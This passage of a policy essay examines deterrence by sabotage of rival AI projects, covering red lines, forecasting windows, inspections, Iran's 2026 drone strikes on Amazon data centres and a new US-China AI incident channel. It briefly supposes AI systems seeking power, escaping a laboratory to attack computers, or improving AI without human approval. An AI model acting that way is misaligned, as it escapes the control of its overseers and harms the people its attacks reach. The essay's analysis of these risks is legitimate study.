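Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a rival down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. A cyberattack meant to destroy hardware would have to reach many kinds of equipment in many organisations before somebody turned off the power. Even Stuxnet, usually considered a success, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Missiles and drones would have similar difficulty reaching enough targets.

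Abecassis's essay for MIRI also draws on two role-playing exercises, "Superintelligence Rising" and "AI 2027". The players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed progress on both sides. Abecassis has not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. Abecassis admits that the sample is small, and the results also depend on what the organisers assumed sabotage could do.

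Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that better algorithms and chips would continue to spread after an attack on a data centre. Eventually a developer might be able to match today's best models without a very large site. They therefore expect deterrence to slow AI progress for a while, but think a permanent stop is implausible.

A delay may be enough, though, if the attacker is close behind. Suppose one country is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by six months. Its lead is gone, although neither country has stopped building. If it retaliates and delays its rival by six months, it regains its lead, and both countries have lost half a year. A state several years behind would gain little from a single six-month delay, and would have to attack repeatedly or do far more damage. Sabotage is therefore most useful to a close competitor, which also has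 the best chance of catching up without it.

Deterrence requires more than delay, because the leading state has to decide that the attempt isn't worth making. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a credible threat would achieve this, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up to avoid sabotage or continues and is sabotaged. Continuing at least offers some chance of success, so the threat gives the state little reason to give up.

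Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival determined to build superintelligence. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If its enemies reserved their most serious threats for the most dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, it might choose safer ones. And if it ignored every warning, other states would at least know what kind of rival they faced. These benefits are real but much smaller than the original promise that no power would dare to make the attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja still think that in practice a state expecting such a strong response would not pursue dominance at all costs.

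Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see another benefit in delay, which would give researchers longer to learn how to control advanced AI and society longer to adapt. But they warn that a long stand-off could also reward developers for building systems meant to prevail over a powerful enemy, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power for themselves. They can't say which effect would be larger.

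### Hidden and hardened projects

AI projects are vulnerable partly because their owners have not tried very hard to protect them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this to change as governments become more involved. A well-funded project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in its own software, and better surveillance could make secret physical sabotage harder. Even states with excellent cyber forces have seldom done severe, precisely targeted damage with cyberattacks, including in wartime. If cyberattacks and secret sabotage stopped working, a state could maintain its threat only with missiles, and it might fire them at the wrong data centre, especially if its rival had begun to hide its work.

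The escalation ladder would then have no steps between spying and bombing. A government would have no mild way to show that it was serious, because spying would achieve nothing as a threat and bombing might start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protection on this scale would take a long time and slow the developer down. They also argue that if a state fortified its project despite negotiations and milder attacks, others would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could consider stronger measures. The commenter who answered for the original paper suggested that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data centre while its rival was still building it.

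RAND's researchers recommend nearly the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller base their plan for a more resilient AI industry on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise proposes to hide, disperse, harden and actively defend parts of the American AI industry. One government could therefore see a bid for domination in a reinforced building that another considers a sensible precaution.

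Strong protection would leave little reason to attack, but it takes years to build, and a rival that saw its chance disappearing might act before the work was finished. Israel reasoned similarly when it bombed the Osirak reactor before startup. Protection would be safer if both countries built it gradually and early, before either believed the other was close to superintelligence.

MAIM's preference for openness could also make AI models easier to steal. Delaney notes that people who favour openness might advise laboratories not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that could see into a project and disrupt it quietly would be less likely to bomb it. They might also advise building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. But weaknesses that let in China's spies might also let criminals and terrorists steal a model, and Hendrycks and colleagues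 want to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from those groups.

### What Iran's attack on Amazon showed

Until recently, attacks on data centres happened mostly in war games. The day after the United States and Israel began their 2026 campaign against Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. In mid-September, a damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

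On September 15 Amazon announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates. Its Bahrain region had damage in several zones and was effectively out of service, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, for the trade publication CRN. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) adds that several of the sites struck in March could not be restarted. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain in a later cruise missile attack, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

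These attacks support the premise that data centres are vulnerable. The buildings are large and stay in one place, and a single campaign put some of them out of use for at least six months. But Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions, so much of the work could continue elsewhere. A company training a model might do the same if it had enough spare chips at another site, and its project could then be delayed by much less than six months.

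The strikes provide very little evidence about deterrence. Iran was already at war, so it didn't have to consider whether attacking a data centre would start one. Its state broadcaster presented the strikes as retaliation, not as an attempt to keep the United States from gaining a lead in AI (Press TV, *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation*, 2026). The data centres were also in Bahrain and the UAE, which are small, close to Iran and have no nuclear weapons. Attacking a data centre in Texas during peacetime would be a very different decision for China.

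Direct evidence for MAIM would be a government or company giving up an AI project because it feared sabotage. The closest case in the Gulf is a planned 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI had agreed to be its first tenant, but by September it had not signed a lease and the deal appeared to have stalled, according to the Hindustan Times article. The danger of further attacks may have contributed, though nobody has established that it did. Even if it did, OpenAI could build in a safer country, in which case the threat would have changed where the company developed AI without slowing it much.

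### Would anyone dare to sabotage a nuclear power?

Rehman and colleagues argue that the basic threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The leading country might also reach superintelligence before it was attacked and use it to prevent the attack, in which case the threat would fail when it was most needed.

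A smaller attack is easier to carry out, but the victim could still threaten a severe response. Wildeford and Delaney point to the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy, under which the United States might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government considering sabotage might therefore decide to risk domination by the United States rather than nuclear war.

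Suppose China's leaders were certain that an American AI project would leave them dominated. They count domination as a loss of 100 and nuclear war as a further loss of 500. If a strike were sure to stop the project, they would do better to strike if the chance of nuclear war was below 20%. If the strike had only an even chance of working, that limit would fall to 10%. If they also saw only a 50% chance that the project would lead to domination, it would fall to 5%. Doubts about AI, sabotage and the American response each weaken the threat, and their effects multiply.

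Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American nuclear policy to make a different point. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has brought down its power grid. They conclude that a threat can deter without being precise. This may be true, but it supports threats to defend data centres at least as much as threats to attack them. If vague American threats have protected the power grid, similar threats could protect American AI projects, which would make China's threat of sabotage less believable.

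Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, protect them, and make it hard for an enemy to know what to hit. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules. They add that accepting MAIM would mean giving up a possible American bid for dominance, which some people in Washington would not want to do.

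Norms would also have to change before the threat was very credible. Governments now treat training a model as a normal commercial activity and a missile attack on a data centre as an outrage, though cyberattacks have become fairly common. Critics at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rivals would be defending themselves. They expect opinion to change, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But opinion on nuclear weapons changed only after two cities had been destroyed and both superpowers had built large arsenals. The threat of sabotage is meant to work before anyone has superintelligence, and there may be no equally clear demonstration of the danger by then.

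Whether the threat holds depends as much on how the target responds as on the attacker's willingness to act. Delaney thinks the United States would probably back down if China showed that it was serious, because the American public cares far more about avoiding a nuclear war than about achieving world dominance. China could make backing down easier by limiting its own AI projects too. If it attacked American data centres while racing ahead itself, it would probably provoke escalation. American leaders might also refuse to back down for fear of looking weak, or because they took the threats for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

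### Would the threat make war more likely?

If sabotage can only delay a rival's project, a state may have to threaten something worse to deter the rival. Abecassis explains this with the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that its plan will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will suffer for trying, even if the plan succeeds. Denial is usually more stable. MAIM starts as denial, but its last step, wider hostilities, is punishment.

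Suppose a state would spend 10 on a superintelligence project and gain 100 if it succeeded. If rivals were certain to stop the project, the state would lose 10 by trying, so it would not try. If their sabotage failed one time in five, the state would go ahead, because its average net gain would be 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Sabotage alone would deter the state only if it worked more than 90% of the time. If leaders valued success at 1,000, perhaps because they expected to dominate the world, sabotage would have to work more than 99% of the time.

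If sabotage worked 80% of the time, rivals would also have to threaten punishment to deter a state from trying to build superintelligence. If the state expected to gain 100 from success, any additional harm above 10 would be enough, as long as the state suffered it whether or not the project succeeded. If it expected to gain 1,000, the harm would have to exceed 190. The threatened punishment therefore has to be more violent when superintelligence looks more valuable. States also dislike risk, and Abecassis accepts that leaders might not gamble even when the average outcome favoured it. But that caution could disappear if they thought their rival was about to win.

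Rehman and colleagues fear that each country would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Unclear red lines and poor visibility would make this worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM would work only if the important officials on both sides already believed in it. If one government considered large training runs harmless and the other considered them a bid for dominance, the first could end up in a confrontation it did not foresee.

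Hendrycks and Khoja object that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. Governments would spy on each other's projects, misjudge them and consider attacking them even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might even choose open war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' work. They argue that MAIM would at least give governments a milder option to try first and a reason to negotiate.

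The strength of this reply depends on whether states are going to sabotage each other's AI projects anyway. If so, agreed steps and regular talks would probably make the sabotage less dangerous. If not, a declared policy of sabotage would create a new danger. The hostile Chinese reaction to CNAS's discussion of strikes suggests that even talk of such a policy can do some damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim to know whether deterrence or an unrestrained race would carry the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and nobody else has produced evidence that could settle the question.

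Instead of MAIM, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, while improving their intelligence gathering, keeping up with each other's progress and protecting their societies against AI-enabled attacks. He admits that these promises would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead would have a strong reason to break its promise. The plan works better if, as Mazarr expects, superintelligence arrives in many small and uneven steps, so that no single step makes an attack seem urgent.

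### Does China expect to lose so badly?

All of this assumes that the state behind in the race foresees a disaster. By Delaney's definition, Chinese leaders would have to expect that if the United States alone developed superintelligence, either the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power.

There is little public sign that China expects a rival to gain a decisive lead in AI soon. Mazarr finds that, according to most reports on official Chinese views, experts there do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual, and consider the spread and use of AI as important as the power of the best models. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Delaney writes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models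 can lead to superintelligence.

China might also believe that it could avoid the disaster by keeping up. Wildeford and Delaney argue that superintelligence would not bring domination if others had nearly equal systems, and that Chinese spies could probably steal an American model. The commenter who defended MAIM agreed that the gap between countries is what matters, and counted theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap. Theft is also much less likely than a missile strike to start a war. But a stolen model might not be enough if China had too few chips to run it on a large scale.

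Hendrycks and Khoja think that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do. They add that intelligence services routinely spy on rivals and military hackers routinely prepare attacks, and that neither needs to accept a theory about superintelligence to do so. This is a good reason to expect China to have the means of attack ready, but a weaker reason to expect its leaders to use them, because preparing an attack requires far less conviction than ordering one.

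Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose its power in this way. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that it will sabotage American AI seriously enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM will restrain the United States. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and Mazarr would presumably put the first much lower.

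The same figures imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), which Delaney does not calculate, that China does serious damage to American AI and the United States refuses to back down. If a persuasive forecast made Chinese leaders certain that American superintelligence would ruin them, and nothing else changed, the chance that MAIM restrains the United States would rise from 25% to 36%. The chance of sabotage followed by American defiance would also rise, from 17% to 24%.

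## Would sharper forecasts make deterrence by sabotage steadier?

Even if Chinese leaders were certain that American superintelligence would ruin them, they would still have to decide when to act, and American leaders would have to guess what would provoke them. A threat of sabotage therefore needs a red line, a stated threshold of AI development that would trigger sabotage or attack if crossed. Abecassis's essay for MIRI sets three conditions for such a line: a state can't get the dangerous capability without crossing it, its rival can monitor it, and both sides know where it is. The launch of a nuclear missile meets all three, but Wildeford and Delaney find nothing as unmistakable in AI development.

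### Where would the line be?

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human help. In 2024, scientists from several countries similarly suggested that AI should not improve itself or other AI unless people expressly approve the work and take part in it. But *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval, so a laboratory where one manager approves ten thousand experiments every morning might claim to comply.

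Abecassis objects that a line at full automation comes about as late as possible, and that laboratories would approach it gradually. Suppose AI systems do 60% of a laboratory's research in January and their share rises by three percentage points a month. By November they do 90%, though no month looked very different from the one before. A rival waiting for full automation might not notice when it happened. Strategists call this "salami slicing", because each step is too small to justify a war. AI also tends to improve at many tasks together, so a company that only wanted to sell a better programming assistant could bring its models closer to automating AI research.

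Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to disrupt it. They also argue that a line can be inexact and still work, just as laws that use words like "reasonable" still affect how people behave. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down, yet the possibility makes Russia more careful. But NATO can follow the aircraft on radar, so the only doubt is about the response. With AI, rivals would also be unsure whether anything had happened that called for a response.

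Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that an opponent can safely approach an exact line, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent well away. He adds that leaders dislike rigid commitments, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, as "AGI" is. They would start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks.

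Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. These steps take a long time and foreign governments can see them, so a state would depend less on forecasting and more on detection. An early line would delay some of the benefits of AI. It would also cover many projects that were never going to produce a decisive lead, so a state that used force to uphold it could attack ordinary businesses.

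### Could a rival see a crossing in time?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts it, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He writes that American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

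Arnold thinks governments would focus too much on chips and data centres and too little on advances in methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to build than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts, spread over many laboratories. And spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to win, so closer observation could raise tensions.

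Others share some of these doubts. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls the visibility of thresholds one of the most obvious limits to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, and CNAS acknowledges that there may be no distinct or observable moment when AGI arrives.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for poor visibility, as they do for MAIM's other dangers, and hope that inspections will improve visibility, partly with the help of AI. Arnold objects that deterrence can't depend on tools that don't exist yet. Abecassis finds the plan circular because a state is supposed to threaten sabotage to make its rival accept inspections, but can't tell when the rival has crossed the line until it has inspections. To get around this, the state might have to threaten things unconnected with dangerous AI, which its rival would probably see as blackmail.

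### A crossing expected in month 12

A sharp forecast could make up for some of what a government cannot see. Suppose one state, the builder, has an AI project approaching the line, and another, the watcher, is threatening sabotage. The watcher expects the builder to cross the line in month 12, and sabotage works only before the crossing.

If the crossing is equally likely to come at any time between months 0 and 24, a watcher that waits until month 8 has a one-in-three risk of being too late. If it is equally likely to come at any time between months 11 and 13, waiting until month 8 carries no risk. The expected date is month 12 in both cases, but a watcher willing to accept a 10% risk of being too late could wait about 11.2 months with the narrow forecast and only about 2.4 months with the wide one.

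The two governments could use that time to negotiate. If talks had a 10% chance of producing an agreement in any given month, the chance of an agreement before the watcher's deadline would rise from about 22% to 69%. The watcher could also give a clearer warning, saying which step it objected to, when it expected that step, and what it would do as the date approached. A government that expects trouble at some point in the next two years can say little more than that it is worried.

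A narrow forecast also protects the builder from early false alarms. Suppose the watcher receives a report in month 3 that the builder will cross the line within three months, and such reports are 80% accurate. With the wide forecast, the watcher already put the chance of this at 14%, and the report raises it to 40%. The narrow forecast rules out a crossing that soon, so the watcher can ignore the report.

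By month 10 the narrow forecast has the opposite effect. The watcher now expects a crossing within three months, whatever its spies report. If the builder had quietly given up, the watcher might take the lack of activity as proof of concealment, much as American analysts did with Iraq in 2002. A watcher with only the wide forecast would be less sure, and might let month 12 pass without feeling it had to act.

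This assumes that the narrow forecast is accurate. If it is right only half the time, and the crossing is otherwise equally likely to come at any point in the 24 months, waiting until month 11 carries a 23% risk of being too late. Experts still disagree by a decade or more about when AGI will arrive, so a government should be suspicious of any forecast said to be accurate to within two months.

### What would the builder do about the deadline?

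The builder can also work out the watcher's deadline and try to beat it. Suppose a crash programme would bring the crossing forward by three months, to between months 8 and 10. A watcher that still planned to act in month 11 would always be too late. If it couldn't tell whether the builder had sped up, it could safely wait only until month 8. The chance of a negotiated agreement by then would be 57% instead of about 69%.

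A builder in a hurry might also take less care. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that AI companies usually report giving outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes the change partly to competition. A government racing to finish before an attack would be under more pressure than those companies.

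Deception is also more useful against a narrow forecast. If false reports of technical trouble persuaded the watcher that the crossing would come between months 15 and 17, a builder on its original schedule would finish before the watcher felt any urgency. If the watcher instead expected the crossing at any time in two years, the same apparent delay of three or four months would hardly change its plans. Arnold expects states to spread such false information because a state that looks further behind is less likely to be sabotaged.

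The builder could also prepare its defences for the dangerous months. Keeping every engineer and guard on high alert for two years would be exhausting and expensive, but doing so from month 8 to month 11 might be practical. Before month 8, it could move chips to other sites and store copies of its models abroad. If the watcher saw these preparations, it might act before they were complete.

The most dangerous response would be for the builder to attack first. In Arnold's account, each side expects to be attacked once it looks close to superintelligence, so each wants to move first. If the builder expects sabotage in month 8, it might strike the watcher's cyber units or missile bases in month 7. This would be a preemptive attack, because the builder would believe the watcher was about to act. The watcher might foresee it and attack in month 6 instead, giving the builder a reason to move in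 month 5. In theory, this continues until both sides want to attack immediately.

Real governments would probably stop well before that, because attacking has its own consequences and each month of peace leaves time for an agreement. They would also have less reason to start if striking first gained little. The United States could not destroy all of China's ways of sabotaging a data centre in one attack, so even an American government that knew the deadline might see no advantage in striking first.

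Finally, the builder might never cross the line. Suppose the watcher threatens to act against any training run on more than 100,000 chips. The builder could use 95,000, or divide the work into several smaller runs. A perfectly accurate forecast that it would not cross the line would then wrongly reassure the watcher. Iran stayed just short of a nuclear weapon for years. If an AI builder did the same, it could wait to take the final step, and the watcher would have to forecast a sudden political decision instead of a technical date, which is usually harder.

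### Secret forecasts and shared ones

The effect of a sharp forecast also depends on who knows about it.

| Who has the sharp forecast | What the watcher does | What the builder does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the watcher | Prepares to act by month 11 | Carries on, unaware of the deadline | An attack that a warning might have prevented |
| Only the builder | Plans for a crossing in any month from 0 to 24 | Knows how long it has to finish or hide | An attack long before the crossing, or a missed crossing |
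| Both, secretly | Prepares to act by month 11 | Carries on, thinking the watcher is unsure | The builder ignores a real threat |
| Both, openly | Announces a deadline and seeks talks | Negotiates, hides, hurries or strikes first | Each side tries to act before the other |

The builder will usually know more than the watcher, because it runs the laboratory, but this advantage can also hurt it. Even if the builder knows it is a year from crossing the line, the watcher may attack in month 2, because it can't rule out an early crossing and has no reason to believe the builder's assurances.

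If the builder and the watcher each hold the same forecast in secret, they agree about the facts but can still blunder into a conflict. The builder thinks it has time before the watcher finds out, but the watcher already knows. As in the nuclear games, the watcher's intelligence can't deter the builder until the builder knows the watcher has it.

An openly shared forecast at least gives both sides a date to negotiate around. Sarah Kreps argues that aligning forecasts is becoming more important than aligning intentions. She imagines governments and companies building separate simulation systems that share rules for assumptions and stress tests, so rivals could compare likely consequences without handing over their models. Published test results and records of chip and electricity use could help them follow each other's progress.

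Kreps recognises that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that opens up may lose out to one that stays secret. China might decide that secrecy gave it an advantage. She hopes that rivals could open up in small, verifiable steps, since both want to avoid a catastrophic mistake. That seems most plausible when they disagree about the facts. If both could see that one was about to gain a decisive lead, a shared forecast would only confirm the fears of the state that was behind. Peace would be easier to keep if the builder were willing to give something up before the deadline and neither side gained much by attacking first.

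### Why a state might refuse to let inspectors in

A watcher would believe the builder's stated date only if it could check it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) show in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that checking can be hard to arrange because inspectors who look for forbidden weapons may also learn where a state is vulnerable. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the agreement.

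An invented example shows how the requirements can conflict. Suppose a state that cheats has a 10% chance of completing the forbidden weapon in a given period. The attempt costs 1, success is worth 60 more than being caught and punished, and keeping the agreement is worth 10 more than losing it. If monitoring detects an unfinished attempt with probability t, and the small discount on future gains is ignored, Coe and Vaynman's condition for honesty is

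(0.1 + 0.9 × t) × 10 ≥ 0.1 × 60 − 1

so t must be at least 44%. Suppose also that inspections good enough to detect more than 55% of attempts would reveal so many weaknesses that the inspecting state would attack. The two states can then agree on anything between 44% and 55%. But if the weapon were worth 80 to the cheat instead of 60, monitoring would have to detect at least 67% of attempts, and no agreement would be possible. A technology that promises a decisive lead is therefore especially hard to control.

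In this model, agreement is difficult because inspections would reveal more than whether a state is cheating. If they revealed only that, the two sides could always agree, despite their distrust, on inspections thorough enough to deter cheating, however tempting the weapon was.

Coe and Vaynman find this difficulty in several periods. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 partly because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without inspections. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count. The arms races they study account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries, though Coe and Vaynman do not attribute all of that to the problem of inspections.

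Data centres look like a difficult case. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost the same and are spread throughout the economy. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspecting a company's models closely enough to rule out military use might reveal its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces meant to use its products. Even counting chips would show a saboteur which buildings mattered most.

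MAIM's defenders see some of this exposure as an advantage, since they want AI projects to remain visible and vulnerable. In Coe and Vaynman's model, however, that vulnerability makes a state refuse inspections. To accept inspections, the builder would have to believe that the watcher would use what it learned only to punish a violation, and nobody can enforce that promise either.

A more modest scheme would give warning without limiting anyone's progress. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to alter, and a joint office would compare them with lists of chips. If something looked wrong, the office could ask for limited access to the site. Special hardware might confirm how a company had used its chips without revealing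 the company's methods.

This would in effect create a shared forecast, since each government would know when the other's largest runs were due to start. Daley suggests that two states might both want such warnings if neither expects a small lead to last. A state that expected to gain a lasting, decisive lead would have little reason to give its rival notice. States are therefore most likely to accept the scheme when the danger of preventive attack is already fairly low.

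Better technology would not necessarily solve the problem either. Daley argues that AI will help inspectors detect violations, but will also help them infer other secrets from the same data. If the two sides reveal less to protect those secrets, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand more inspections. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable, and neither came from seismologists. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

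Vaynman and Volpe would instead try to make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. Leading states and companies would form a kind of cartel, whose members might agree to use separate hardware or verifiable markers for AI in weapons. They point out that long-range missiles and space rockets looked similar on the ground until governments put the missiles in remote underground silos. But their plan assumes that the major powers will reach important milestones at about the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly public. It offers less help against a sudden lead from civilian research, because a model trained only for business could still give its country a decisive advantage.

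Uncertainty may sometimes help states reach agreements. In a later book on arms control, Vaynman finds that doubts about a rival's domestic politics, for instance during a change of leader, can lead adversaries to agree. Some sign lightly monitored deals to hedge against change, while others take a calculated risk on intensive inspections. The finding concerns political rather than technological uncertainty, so vague AI forecasts may not have the same effect. But it does suggest that governments can make agreements before they know everything they would like to know.

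### Plans that depend less on a date

A government could instead prepare for AGI in ways that are useful whenever it arrives, as in Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy. A more resilient AI industry and defences against a rival's new weapons would discourage an attack in month 5 as well as in month 20. The strategy is also meant to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible in a world with advanced AI.

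Building defences still requires some forecasting. The government would have to know what kind of weapons to defend against and when to start building. If new defences took 18 months to build and the rival was 12 months from AGI, they would arrive too late. But a rough forecast might be enough, because building defences early wastes some money, whereas attacking early could start an unnecessary war.

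Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual promises and stronger protection, a plan he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". He wants each country to be able to retaliate in many ways after an attack, as the nuclear powers can, so that neither expects to get away with striking first. He also expects the more likely dangers to come from terrorists, criminals and AI systems that escape control, none of which a strike on China would prevent. Protection against hackers or engineered diseases would be useful even if the race never produced superintelligence.

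Mazarr's plan depends on AI progress being gradual, though it doesn't need a precise date. He accepts that everything could change if a single profound threshold appeared and one side faced strategic defeat. The plan's promises might then fail, but resilience would still be worth having, so it is the safer part to rely on.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to set up a channel for talks on AI that might one day carry shared warnings. Trump and Xi told their representatives to create it in May 2026, but the two sides had signed nothing by mid-September, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Days later, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they had just held their first dialogue on the subject.

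On September 25, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Agreeing on a term is a small step, and it does not mean that they agree on what superintelligence could do or when to expect it.

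In a speech in New York on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either country quickly warn the other of a serious incident, and that the wider talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later he still expected talks that month, but neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

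These announcements do not commit either country to reveal how close it is to AGI, declare a training run or agree on a red line. The channel is for incidents, so the two governments would use it after something had already gone wrong. It could still help if a dangerous AI system escaped from a laboratory and began attacking computers in the other country, whose government might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. It would be less useful after an unexplained failure in a data centre. American officials could ask whether China had caused the failure, but a government that had chosen covert sabotage would have good reason to deny it.
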